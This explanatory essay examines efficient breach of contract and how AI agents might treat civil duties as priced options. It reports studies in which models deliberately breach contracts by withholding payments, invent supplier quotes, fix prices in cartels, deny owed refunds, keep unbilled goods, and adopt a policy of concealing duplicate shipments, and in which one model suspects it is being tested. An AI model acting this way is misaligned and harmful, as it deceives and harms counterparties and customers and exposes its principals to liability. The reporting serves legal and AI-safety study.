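# What would happen to commerce if AI agents treated contracts and civil duties as options

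## Breach, damages and the idea of a duty as an option

A contract is an agreement that the courts will enforce. A party who fails to do what a contract requires, and has no legal excuse, is in breach. In the common-law countries (England, the United States and others whose law grew out of the decisions of English judges), the usual remedy is money. The other party, or counterparty, sues, and the court orders a payment. Courts only rarely order the party in breach to perform. Much the same is true of torts, which are civil wrongs that don't depend on a contract, such as careless driving or taking someone else's goods. The victim sues, and a successful claim generally ends in a payment. Contract and tort both create what may be called civil duties, which one private party owes to another and which the other usually enforces by claiming money.

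The usual consequence of breaching a civil duty is having to pay money, so a calculating person can see the duty as a choice between performing it and paying damages. Lawyers and economists have argued about this view for more than a century, nearly always with human traders in mind. An AI agent here means an AI system that plans and acts for a person or firm, its principal, for example by negotiating, ordering, paying or withholding payment. Such an agent could make this calculation for every contract its principal holds and repeat it whenever a price moved. The effect on commerce would depend partly on how the calculation works and partly on whether the law offers the choice at all.

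### The machine part

Suppose a seller promises a buyer a machine part for $10,000, payable on delivery. The part is worth $13,000 to the buyer, so the buyer stands to gain $3,000. Before delivery, a third party who needs the part more urgently offers the seller $14,500. The seller has only one part, and the buyer cannot get another elsewhere.

If the seller breaches, the court will award expectation damages, which is money meant to leave the victim of a breach as well off as performance would have. Here that is $3,000, the amount the buyer would have gained from performance. (If the buyer had paid in advance, the award would be $13,000, because it would also include the price.) The seller collects $14,500 from the third party, pays the buyer $3,000 and keeps $11,500, compared with the $10,000 it would have received by keeping the contract. The buyer gets $3,000 instead of the part, and the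 third party gets the part at a price it was willing to pay. Economists call this an efficient breach because it leaves the breaching party better off after full compensation and nobody worse off.

The interesting feature of the example is the point at which the seller changes course. Write *p* for the contract price, *v* for what the part is worth to the buyer and *b* for the third party's bid. Expectation damages are *v* − *p*. Breach pays the seller only if

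*b* − (*v* − *p*) > *p*, that is, only if *b* > *v*.

The contract price does not affect whether the seller breaches. The seller breaches when the third party bids more than the part is worth to the buyer, and otherwise delivers. A bid of $12,000 is well above the contract price, but the seller would keep only $9,000 after damages and so has no reason to accept it. That is the right result if the aim is to get the part to whoever has the best use for it, since a bid of $12,000 does not show that the third party's use is better than the buyer's.

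The same threshold applies when no third party makes an offer but the seller's costs rise, as *Efficient Breach* (Klass, 2014) shows with a similar example. Suppose the seller has not yet made the part, and the cost of making it jumps to $12,000. Delivery would lose the seller $2,000 and breach would lose $3,000, so the seller delivers. If the cost jumps to $14,000 instead, delivery would lose $4,000, so the seller breaches and pays the damages. The seller switches to breach once the cost passes $13,000, which is what the part is worth to the buyer.

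The buyer's spending raises the threshold for breach. Suppose that fitting the part requires $2,000 of preparation, which the buyer's figure of $13,000 already allows for, and that the buyer has spent the money before the third party bids. Breach would now cost the buyer that $2,000 as well as the $3,000 gain, so damages rise to $5,000. Selling elsewhere would leave the seller with only $9,500, so the seller delivers. This is the right outcome, because with the preparation already paid for, the part is worth $15,000 to the buyer, more than the third party's bid.

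Other measures of damages do worse on this test. Courts could limit the buyer to restitution, which returns whatever the buyer had handed over, or to reliance damages, which cover what the buyer lost by acting on the promise. Both would be zero in the original example, because the buyer has neither paid nor prepared. The seller would then sell to anyone who bid more than $10,000, including someone who values the part at $11,000 when the buyer values it at $13,000. Heavier awards can deter breach even when a third party has the better use for the part. If damages were $6,000, the seller would keep only $8,500 of the third party's money, less than the buyer's $10,000, and would therefore deliver to the buyer.

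This comparison answered a question that the American lawyers Lon Fuller and William Perdue had raised in 1936, which was why a court should "compensate" a disappointed buyer by awarding a gain that the buyer never had. Robert Birmingham in 1970, and then Richard Posner in the 1972 textbook that made the idea famous, replied in effect that only this award makes the seller bear the buyer's full loss. Klass adds that few economically minded scholars would now defend the theory in so simple a form. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a standard summary of American contract law, tentatively welcomed the theory but warned that courts often cannot measure value with the certainty it needs, and that disputes cost money, which matters most when the sum at stake is small. A claim for $3,000 is small enough for this to matter. But even if the damages were exact and the seller paid them promptly,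 the disagreement about what a contractual duty *is* would remain.

### Perform or pay

The idea that the seller has a choice goes back to *The Path of the Law* (1897), a lecture by Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge and later a justice of the US Supreme Court. Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law, and nothing else, to look at it as a bad man would, caring only about the material consequences of his actions. To such a man, the duty to keep a contract is only "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it". Holmes claimed that this view was old. In a case about a promise to grant a lease, the English judge Edward Coke had refused to order the promisor to grant it, on the ground that the promisor meant to keep the choice between granting the lease and paying damages.

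In the lecture, Holmes denied that he was speaking as a cynic and offered the bad man as a device for separating legal questions from moral ones. He also allowed an exception for the relatively few cases in which a court will order performance and punish a defendant who disobeys. He thought one could sensibly speak of a duty in those cases. Klass notes that Holmes ascribed the choice between performing and paying to the bad man, whereas the later theory of efficient breach ascribes it to the law itself. On that theory, if the award prices the breach correctly, the seller *ought* sometimes to breach.

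Posner (2009), in *Let Us Never Blame a Contract Breaker*, argues that a person who signs a contract acquires an option to perform or pay damages. Someone who pays has not really broken a promise, because the promise was always to do one or the other, whatever its wording. It does not matter whether the breach was deliberate or motivated by a better offer. Posner argues that giving up a better offer is a real cost of performing, and that punishing people for avoiding it would only keep goods with those who value them less. On his account, a promise to perform or pay also partly insures the buyer, which explains why sellers must pay even when events beyond their control prevent delivery.

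The finance vocabulary is meant fairly literally. *A Critique of the Efficient Performance Hypothesis* reports that the legal scholar Richard Brooks compared expectation damages to a call option, a right to buy something at a set price. The comparison fits because the promisor decides whether to perform or pay. In the example, the seller can pay $3,000 to get out of the delivery without asking the buyer first.

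If the buyer could instead insist on specific performance, a court order to deliver, the seller would have to buy a release from the contract. The buyer would want at least $3,000 for it and the seller would pay at most $4,500. Posner expects haggling over the $1,500 difference to be costly and sometimes to fail, leaving the part with the buyer who values it less. American courts reserve such orders mainly for cases where money would not be adequate compensation, as with unique goods. In civil-law countries, whose legal systems descend from Roman and canon law, the victim of a breach has a general right to specific performance, though Posner doubts how far courts honour it in practice. The idea of a duty as an option therefore applies to the common law in particular, and an agent that trades across borders could not assume it holds everywhere.

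The ordinary view of promises conflicts with treating a duty as an option. Shiffrin, in *The Divergence of Contract and Promise* (2007), holds that someone who promises to do something must do it unless the other party releases them, and that paying the financial equivalent does not discharge the obligation. On this view, the seller who takes the $14,500 and sends the buyer $3,000 has still wronged the buyer, despite compensating them.

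Shiffrin argues that American law treats breach as something with a price, and she criticises it for doing so. Her evidence is the remedies. Courts generally award money instead of ordering performance, don't award punitive damages (extra sums meant to punish), and hold the party in breach liable only for losses that were foreseeable when the parties made the contract. If breach were a wrong, she argues, courts would look to what was foreseeable at the time of the breach; using the earlier date makes sense if the contract sets a price for getting out. She doesn't want courts to enforce morality as such, but she worries that a law that puts prices on promises makes it harder for decent people to stay decent, in a society that relies on their keeping promises. Posner and Shiffrin therefore largely agree about what American courts do to a seller who breaches, but they disagree about what the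 seller promised and whether the courts' practice is a good one.

Shavell (2009) takes a middle position in *Why Breach of Contract May Not Be Immoral*, pointing out that contracts leave most contingencies unmentioned, so a breach often happens in circumstances the promise was never meant to cover. Shiffrin (2009), in *Could Breach of Contract Be Immoral?*, objects to inferring what people promised from what they would have agreed to had they thought about it, and maintains that a commitment to perform requires performance unless the parties say otherwise. Shavell's argument seems stronger for a freak event than for the machine part, because a higher bid is about the most foreseeable thing that can happen to a seller. Parties who want an exit at $3,000 can write one into the contract, and a seller who then pays and leaves has not breached.

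### Prices and sanctions

*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) draws a distinction that helps separate the two readings. A price is money a person must pay to do what is permitted, and a sanction is a detriment officials impose for doing what is forbidden. The fee at a parking meter is a price, and the fine for blocking a fire hydrant is a sanction, even if each is $50. A driver who pays the meter has done everything the city requires, but one who blocks the hydrant has broken the law, even after budgeting for the fine and paying it promptly.

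In these terms, Posner treats the seller's $3,000 as a price, and Shiffrin objects that the law charges a price where it should mark a wrong. Tort law shows why the label has consequences. Holmes compared eminent domain, the power of the state or someone it authorises to take property on payment of its value, with conversion, the tort of treating someone else's goods as one's own. He observed that where the goods cannot be given back, the taker in either case pays the fair value that a jury sets, and the bad man will see no difference between the two.

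Suppose instead that the seller delivers the machine part, and the third party then takes it from the buyer's yard without asking and posts the buyer a cheque for $13,000. As before, the part has gone to the better use and the buyer has its full value, but hardly anyone would call this a purchase. A court can order the third party to return the part and may add punitive damages, and the taking may be a crime. Holmes had set these consequences aside by limiting his comparison to goods that could not be restored and leaving out the criminal law. Craswell's *Instrumental Theories of Compensation* (2003) notes that the legal scholar Daniel Friedmann argued in 1989 that the reasoning behind efficient breach would equally justify "efficient theft".

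The payment for conversion looks like a price but is part of a sanction. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) supplies the usual terms for the underlying choice. Under a liability rule, others may take or damage what someone has if they pay a value that a court sets. Under a property rule, they must first get the owner's consent, at the owner's price. Posner, the leading defender of the option view, does not extend it to every civil duty, and wants something like a property rule for copyright. If infringers owed only compensation, he writes, they could treat the damages as a licence fee, so courts may strip them of their profits to make them negotiate with the owner instead.

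Cooter's distinction between prices and sanctions also matters when a court sets the wrong amount. Prices suit cases in which officials can measure the harm but do not know what conduct is best, because the person who pays can then weigh the harm against the benefit. When officials know what people should do but can only guess at the harm, sanctions are more suitable. A small error in a price changes behaviour. If the court in the machine-part case would award $2,000 where the true loss is $3,000, a bid of $12,500 would make the seller breach, and the part would go to the worse use. A sanction set well above anything the wrongdoer could gain would deter just as well if it were a little higher or lower. An agent that considers only the amounts cannot tell a price from a sanction, because $13,000 paid for wrongly taking a part looks the same in its principal's accounts as $13,000 paid for lawfully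 buying one.

### One breach and a policy of breach

If damages are exact and paid promptly, the economic case for the seller's breach in the example is strong, and there is little to say against it apart from moral objections. But it does not follow that sellers in general should behave this way. A breach policy is a standing rule for deciding when to perform and when to breach, applied across many contracts. Whether such a policy is efficient when many parties use it is a separate question from whether any single breach is efficient.

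Craswell notes that the simple argument establishes only that damages equal to the buyer's own valuation will send the goods to their most valuable use. The same damages also affect how carefully people choose their trading partners, what they find out before signing and what precautions they take against things going wrong, and the amount that is best for one of these purposes may not be best for the others. His point is about choosing a remedy, but it also applies to choosing a policy. The worked example includes only three people and one part, and it holds everything else fixed, including the buyer's willingness to sign another contract on the same terms tomorrow.

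Four things outside the contract can change. Buyers who cannot count on delivery may stop trusting promises in general and spend money on spare stock and second suppliers they did not need before. A seller known to breach whenever breach is profitable may lose customers or have to offer them better terms, and the $11,500 does not include that loss. Damages come from courts, or from settlements based on what a court might award, and courts can hear only a limited number of claims each year. The buyer of a machine part has usually made a promise to someone else that depends on receiving it, so one breach may cause another further down the supply chain.

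These effects need not be large. A single human seller who breaches once in a career produces hardly any of them, which is one reason the textbook example could leave them out. Their size depends on how many parties adopt the policy and how often it leads them to breach. Some may also be self-correcting, for instance if prices come to reflect the risk.

In the example, the seller tested whether the bid exceeded *v*, the value of the part to the buyer. The buyer knows *v*, but a seller usually doesn't, so its policy has to rely on a forecast of what the breach will cost. If damages are exact and certain to be paid, the forecast equals the buyer's loss, and the policy leads only to efficient breaches. If the two differ, the policy still follows the forecast, so it can lead to inefficient breaches.

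### Law-following AI

One response would be to build agents that do not make the calculation. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, should be loyal to their principals only within the bounds of the law. A law-following AI is designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal means. An "AI henchman" is just as loyal, but it considers only what its principal would gain or lose by breaking the law, and breaks it whenever the expected gain is larger. The paper compares the henchman to Holmes's bad man. It adds that although bad men are unavoidable, AI agents are made by people, who can decline to build or deploy bad ones.

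Such an agent would not necessarily deliver the machine part. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which laws a law-following agent must obey and how rigorously. They think that central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and "basic tort law" matter much more than niche rules, and they would perhaps let an agent run some legal risk. Their examples of important law include tort but not contract. Even if the agent must obey contract law, it still has to decide whether breaching and paying damages counts as breaking it. On Posner's reading it does not, because the agent has used an option that the law gave its principal. On the ordinary view of promising it does, although by Shiffrin's own account American remedies do little to reflect that view. For doubtful cases, O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent predict how a court would rule. That does not obviously help here, because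 both sides already knew that a court would find a breach and award $3,000.

In a footnote, O'Keefe and his co-authors follow the legal philosopher David Luban in distinguishing Holmes's bad man from a "very bad man", who breaks the contract, refuses to pay and obstructs the effort to collect. They place the AI henchman nearer to the very bad man. An agent that tells the buyer at once that the part is not coming, and sends $3,000 with the message, is acting on Holmes's prediction. An agent that sells the part and waits to see whether the buyer sues is instead treating $3,000 as the most it is likely to pay for the breach.

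## How AI agents decide whether to perform

Many human sellers would never get round to selling a promised part to a higher bidder and waiting for the first buyer to sue, as an agent might. People pass up profitable breaches for reasons that have little to do with the law of damages. Breach would bring in $1,500 in the machine-part example, but someone at the firm must first notice that a higher bid has come in for a part already promised, and in a business with several hundred open orders that may be nobody's job. Someone must then work out what the buyer could claim. A sales manager may well not know the rule on expectation damages, and a few hours of a lawyer's time would use up much of the gain. Someone must then ring the buyer, perhaps an acquaintance of ten years, to say that the part is not coming. The manager may be ashamed to do that, or may want to avoid an argument.

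Delegating to an AI agent removes the problem of limited attention and most of the cost of legal advice, because the agent can compare each new bid with every open order and estimate the damages each time. Shame and the fear of conflict are harder to delegate. The agent has no history with the buyer and can send notice of a breach as easily as a delivery confirmation. The principal might still be ashamed, but only after learning what the agent did, and a principal with thousands of contracts may look at nothing more detailed than the monthly profit. The buyer could still sue the principal, but that risk restrains the agent only if the agent takes it into account.

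In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues (2025) measured how delegating to a machine affects people's honesty. In their main task, participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. About 95% were honest when they made the reports themselves. Among participants who had a machine report for them, about three quarters were honest when they had to specify what it should report for each roll, but only 12% to 16% were when they just had to set it a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

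A business is more likely to give an agent a goal than a list of contracts to break. A principal who asks for the highest profit on a set of orders has not told the agent to leave any particular buyer without a part, and may never have to think about the buyers. Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either another person or a language model to carry out. The models were far more likely than the people to obey an instruction to cheat outright. Adding instructions against cheating, known as guardrails, made the models less compliant but usually did not eliminate the cheating. Those models are now old, and a false report of a die roll takes money only from the experimenter, so the percentages are weak evidence about breach of contract. The finding about vague goals should hold for longer because it concerns the human principal.

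### The machine as bad man

In *Amoral Machines* (2017), the legal scholar Bryan Casey compared machines with Holmes's bad man. He argued that a firm that wants profit will design its machines around the liability it expects, and will care less about right and wrong than about what a court is likely to do. On this account, the machine behaves like the bad man because its maker has a reason to build it that way. Casey argued that much of the discussion of self-driving cars at the time misjudged these firms by focusing on which moral principles engineers should build into the cars.

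*Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) compares how people and robots respond to legal remedies. A judgment against a person carries blame as well as a financial penalty, and many people obey the law without working out what it would cost to break it. A robot responds to a remedy only as far as its programming or training gives that remedy weight. A robot built to minimise costs will treat damages only as an expense. Damages that are somewhat too low may do little harm when most human sellers would deliver anyway, but they give a machine with no other reason to deliver a lasting incentive to breach.

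This argument fits a machine with a written objective better than it fits the language models behind current AI agents. Developers train these models on human writing, much of which treats promises as binding, and then train them further to behave in ways the developer approves of. A model may therefore have something like scruples that its principal never asked for, but it may also set them aside when the principal asks for profit. Casey's reasoning about incentives can't show which will happen, and the answer might differ between models.

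### Contracts without a court

Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, directly tested the decision to perform. In their simulation, ContractSim, a customer and a caterer deal with each other for eleven weeks. The customer pays in the six odd weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers dishes in the five even weeks, so the last payment falls due after the last delivery. In the harder versions, ingredient prices fluctuate, part of each order may not arrive, and stock spoils.

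Models can negotiate their own contracts in ContractSim, but to study performance separately from bargaining skill, the researchers generated 180 contracts and had each model play both roles under each one. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the games most relevant here, the counterparty was a simple program that kept the contract as long as the model did and stopped dealing once the model broke it. The table gives the share of games in which the model breached first, and the model's payoff. A caterer's payoff is its profit, and a customer's is the money it has left plus the value it places on the dishes.

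| Role | Model | Games in which the model breached first | Deliberate, among classified breaches | Average payoff | Payoff of the compliant program in the same role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 89.6% | $347.1 | $343.8 |
| Customer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 96.3% | $355.8 | $343.8 |
| Customer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 94.9% | $366.1 | $343.8 |
| Caterer | Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 89.3% | $53.9 | $49.0 |
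| Caterer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 27.6% | $40.7 | $49.0 |
| Caterer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 50.0% | $54.7 | $49.0 |

As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment once it had received all the food and the caterer had nothing left to withhold in return. In payment weeks before any breach by the caterer, it kept to the contract 83% of the time, or about five times in six. Withholding the final payment moves money from the caterer to the customer without putting any goods to better use or compensating the caterer, so it is far from efficient breach.

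At first, the caterers' breaches look more like the textbook case. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients. It then stopped on purpose because it judged that losing the payments was cheaper than cooking. The machine-part seller whose costs rose made a similar calculation but had to pay damages. The caterers owed none, so a caterer switches to breach as soon as its costs exceed the payments it has yet to receive. But in the most volatile version of the simulation, the ingredients for a pizza cost at most $8, or roughly $11 including average losses in transit, and the customer valued the pizza at $12 or $20. A caterer who stopped was therefore generally withholding pizzas worth more to the customer than they cost to supply.

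The researchers had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the agents' reasoning and classify the first breach in each game, distinguishing deliberate breaches from planning failures and misreadings of the contract. Averaged over the three models, 93.6% of the customers' breaches were deliberate, against 55.6% of the caterers'. Customers only have to pay a stated sum, so there is little to get wrong. Caterers have to buy the right ingredients in advance, and Gemini 3.6 Flash mostly breached in that role because it planned badly, which also explains how it could breach and still earn less than the compliant program. These shares are approximate because they come from a single reading by one model, and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as customer had no usable reasoning to classify.

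Sajja and Zimmermann's results give little support to Shavell's defence of breach, which is that it often happens in circumstances the promise was never meant to cover. If the models had mainly been reacting to unforeseen trouble, they should have breached less under easier contracts and under contracts with clauses for shortages. But breach was about as common when a compliant party had a 95% chance of meeting the terms as when it had a 55% chance, and clauses allowing substitutions or late delivery made no consistent difference. The models were also quick to stop performing when the other party breached. Against a program that broke the contract at once, they stopped in at least 89.5% of the games where the question arose, although Claude Opus 5 lost almost $20 on average as caterer before it stopped.

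In the table, GPT-5.6 Sol ended about $22, or 6.5%, ahead of the compliant program as customer, and all of that gain came from breach. When the researchers excluded each model's gains from the weeks when it was violating the contract, every model did worse than the compliant program in both roles.

When Sajja and Zimmermann ran the games again, adding to the prompt, the text that sets out an agent's task, greatly reduced breach. The two most effective additions were an instruction not to break the contract first and a statement that the agent would deal with the same party again. With such additions, the models breached first in 2.8% to 13.1% of games. The compliant program breached first in 2.8% of games as caterer, because it occasionally could not meet the terms. With both kinds of addition, the customers' payoffs fell towards the compliant program's, and the caterers' payoffs fell well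 below it. A principal who compared agents by profit alone would therefore prefer the ones without the added instructions.

How far these rates apply to deployed agents depends on the instructions the researchers gave. They told every agent to prioritize its own payoff. They also said that there were no refunds and no communication once the contract was agreed, and that a payment could be any whole number of dollars "including $0", which may have made non-payment look like a permitted move in a game. But they also asked the agent to "perform the contract", so the models had some reason to treat performance as the task.

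The experiment also left out court-awarded damages. The range of 16% to 90% describes agents whose only penalty for breach was losing further dealings, so it doesn't show how the same models would act if a court were likely to rule against them. The omission may be fairly realistic for small sums, since the customer's whole budget was $200 and few caterers would sue over one missing payment out of six. It is less realistic in a version about AI computing services, where every sum was a thousand times larger. Breach remained common in that version and in one about hotel cleaning, where the sums were a hundred times larger.

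### Advice on an efficient breach

In an earlier study, *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) asked five leading models whether a party with a better offer should commit an efficient breach when damages are certain. They collected 158,388 answers, varying the facts and the wording. On identical facts, one model recommended breach 3.9% of the time and another 100% of the time.

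Rizner, in a summary also titled *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, identifies the two models as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell between them, at 71.3%. All five models correctly calculated that breach becomes profitable at about $2,001, and Rizner suggests that they differed in the norms they applied to that result. GPT-5 gave the advice Posner would give, while Claude Opus 4.1 usually gave advice that Shiffrin would find easier to accept. Their answers don't establish that either model has anything like a theory of contract.

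The models also gave some details more weight than the law does. Adding a liquidated-damages clause, which fixes in advance the sum a party must pay for a breach, made them more likely to recommend breach. The increase was 8.9 percentage points on average, 18.1 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 19.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. People have reacted the same way in experiments. The reaction has some justification, because the clause leaves less doubt about what the victim will receive and shows that the parties had thought about breach. But a party who pays under such a clause has still broken the contract rather than used an agreed right to leave it.

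Rizner and Krzus also told the models to act as the client's attorney. This made Claude Opus 4.1 more likely to recommend breach, by 24.4 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro less likely, by 21.0 points. GPT-5 recommended breach 100% of the time with or without the instruction. A firm that gave its agent such an instruction could not predict the effect without testing the particular model.

The study concerns advice, which a human client can reject, whereas an agent with authority over orders and payments would not need to persuade anyone. The question also assumed full compensation, so models that recommended breach were not recommending that the other side bear a loss. All the models named in Rizner's summary date from 2025 and have since had successors. The results show that models can agree on the facts, the law and the arithmetic and still give opposite advice. If many firms use the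 same model, they will receive the same advice at the same time.

A model's advice may be a poor guide to what a later model from the same developer will do. Claude Opus 4.1 hardly ever recommended breach, even when the victim would be fully compensated. Claude Opus 5, playing the caterer in ContractSim, deliberately breached in 67 of 180 games and compensated nobody. The two studies used different models, tasks and instructions, so they don't show which difference explains the gap. A buyer trying to predict how a seller's agent will treat a contract would learn little from knowing which company trained it.

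### A year of running a vending machine

Deployed agents would owe many duties at once, to suppliers and customers as well as to trading partners with written contracts. *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents, comes closer to this situation. The model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. It has to find suppliers, order by email, set prices and deal with complaints, and its score is the money in its account at the end. In the arena, a competitive version of the test, several models run machines at the same location.

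Three models that Anthropic released in 2026 behaved quite differently in these tests. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026), Andon Labs reported finding none of the deception in Claude Opus 4.8 that it had seen in several earlier Claude models, which had lied about paying refunds. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with competitors, though less often. It also earned much less than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, partly because it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and accepted supply prices roughly twice as high.

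Andon Labs observed that when Opus 4.8 turned down something unethical, it seemed to do so because it feared the consequences. In one run it rejected a price-fixing deal as "risky and probably against the rules". An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had cited integrity when refusing such deals. Fear of consequences is the bad man's reason for obeying the law, and it gives an agent no reason to comply when there is no penalty.

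Claude Fable 5 followed in June. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competing distributor. It also reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". In further business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to get it to. Despite the lying and price-fixing, it earned less than Opus 4.7 and finished behind Opus 4.8 in the arena.

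Claude Opus 5 went further and earned more. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it reached an average final balance of $11,182, then a record, while inventing bids from suppliers and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. A refund of a few dollars isn't worth suing over, so the model could neglect its duty to pay at no cost. Lying to a supplier to get a lower price can also be a civil wrong, but the supplier can only sue if it discovers the lie.

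Opus 5 also broke agreements with its rivals, which news reports described as truces. These are much weaker evidence about contracts than that word suggests, because they were deals to fix prices, which competition law generally forbids and courts do not enforce. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to sell drinks for no less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as they agreed. Opus 5's water sales fell to nothing overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty. Customers benefited from the breach, so keeping the agreement would hardly have been better conduct. A model that breaks a price-fixing deal might still keep a lawful supply contract.

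Andon Labs has since tested newer models in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). The paper counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. All three models lied to suppliers by this standard. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and got the competitor to match the invented price. Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games. Opus 5.5 considered colluding with rivals about thirty times and always decided against it, though it still refused customers their refunds.

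Some other conduct in the September tests comes closer to an ordinary breach of civil duty. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that the supplier had never charged it for, and sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote a policy for itself in its notes of not mentioning duplicate shipments. A supplier who sends an order twice by mistake can usually ask for the goods back or for payment, so the note amounts to a small breach policy of keeping any duplicates the supplier doesn't notice.

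OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned the most of any model in the September comparison, $15,515 on average, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. GPT-6 Sol lied and came second with $14,428, and Opus 5.5 lied and earned less than Opus 5. These rankings don't support the idea that dishonesty is more profitable and that competition will select for it. General competence at buying, pricing and keeping the machine full probably affects the final balance more than a few dishonest discounts or unpaid refunds. But a competent model wouldn't necessarily lose money by adding dishonest discounts.

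The simulation may also distort behaviour. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, November 2026), a Chinese report on a newer run, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 spent the year suspecting that it was taking a test. It recalled details from the research paper about the benchmark, took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and doubted that its trading partners were real. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and came twelfth. Such suspicion could bias the results either way. Fable 5 used the unreality of its customers as a reason not to pay one of them, but an agent that expects its conduct to be graded might be more scrupulous than it would be in ordinary trading.

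Tests with real money would help, but so far they are small. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems devise their own businesses and compete for profit in the real world. One business, which sells same-day printed funeral programmes, had made two sales and lost $503. Others on the project's page had made zero to four sales, also at a loss. That is too little trade to show how the agents treat the people they owe.

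## What expectation damages leave out

The caterers and customers in ContractSim never faced a court. An agent whose principal could be sued would need to estimate what a breach would cost the principal. This was easy in the machine-part example, because the court awarded exactly what the buyer had lost and the seller paid at once. Real awards tend to be lower than the loss. Klass calls them "systematically undercompensatory" and attributes this to the claimant's burden of proof and the legal rules that limit recovery. The uncompensated loss is the part of the victim's real loss that the remedy does not cover.

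In principle, a court should value performance as the victim valued it. An official comment to the *Restatement*, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Remedies*, gives the example of a builder who lays the foundation of a monument in someone's yard and then abandons the job. The monument would be ugly enough to lower the price of the house, but the owner can still recover the $6,000 cost of finishing it. In practice, according to the same comment, victims often get a more objective figure, close to the market price, because of the rules on proof, foreseeability and substitute purchases.

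### Losses the court will not count

American courts award damages only for losses that the victim can prove with reasonable certainty. *Contracts* (2024), a Massachusetts jury instruction, adds that this does not mean mathematical certainty. Suppose the buyer wanted the machine part for a new product that would have earned $2,000 in profit, but has no past sales to support the figure. A court may award nothing for that profit, even though the buyer has lost it.

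English courts are more willing to estimate a loss. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a finalist in a beauty contest missed the last round because the organiser had not given her proper notice, and she kept an award of £100 for the lost chance of winning. The *Restatement* allows a similar award when the promise itself depended on a chance event.

The foreseeability rule can bar victims from recovering losses they can prove exactly. In *Hadley v. Baxendale*, decided by England's Court of Exchequer in 1854, the crankshaft of a Gloucester mill broke, and the millers paid a carrier £2 4s. to take it to Greenwich as the pattern for a new one. The carrier was late, the mill stood idle for several extra days, and the millers claimed the lost profits. The court held that the jury should have ignored those profits. A party in breach owes for losses that arise in the usual course of things, and for unusual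 ones only if both sides could have had them in mind when they made the contract. The judges thought most millers who send off a broken shaft would not have to stop work. According to the report of the case, the millers' servant had told the carrier's clerk that the mill was stopped, but the judges treated the carrier as knowing only that the goods were a broken shaft and the customers were millers.

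American courts apply much the same test, and the *Restatement* also lets them reduce an award for foreseeable losses to avoid "disproportionate compensation". Both countries judge foreseeability at the date of the contract. So if a seller's agent learns a week later that the buyer's factory will stand idle without the part, the damages for breach do not increase.

The usual defence of *Hadley* is that it makes buyers disclose how much they stand to lose. Eric Posner (1997) surveys this argument in *Contract Remedies*. A carrier cannot tell which customers would lose a great deal from a late delivery. If it owed everyone full damages, those customers would have no reason to tell it, and it would take the same moderate care with every parcel. Under *Hadley*, they must disclose what is at stake to be fully covered, so the carrier can charge them more and take more care. But under a rule of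 full damages, customers with little at stake would have a reason to offer to accept limited damages for a lower price, and the carrier would learn the same thing. Eric Posner concludes that these arguments do not clearly favour either rule.

He also notes that customers may keep quiet when the carrier has market power, since it could charge them more if it knew how highly they valued the service. The buyer of the machine part would have the same worry. Telling the seller about the extra $2,000 might make that loss foreseeable, but it would also show the seller how much the buyer could afford to pay.

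The duty to mitigate, which denies the victim compensation for any loss it could reasonably have avoided, is easier to defend. If the buyer could get a similar part elsewhere for $11,000, the court would award $1,000 instead of $3,000. That is the right amount, because the breach need not cost more than that. Without the rule, a buyer sure of full compensation would have no reason to look for another part.

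Courts can also award the victim too much. In a 1983 Wisconsin case, which Open Casebook reprints, speech therapist Elaine Lukaszewski left a school board job that paid $10,760 a year for a day-care centre job that paid $13,000. The board hired the only qualified applicant, whose greater experience entitled her to $1,026.64 more than Lukaszewski. An appeal court thought the board had lost nothing, since it got a more valuable therapist for the extra money. The state supreme court disagreed and awarded the board the $1,026.64, because it had neither expected nor wanted the additional experience. If that experience was worth anything to the board, the award overcompensated it. Even after paying the damages, Lukaszewski was about $1,200 better off over the year for changing jobs, before legal costs.

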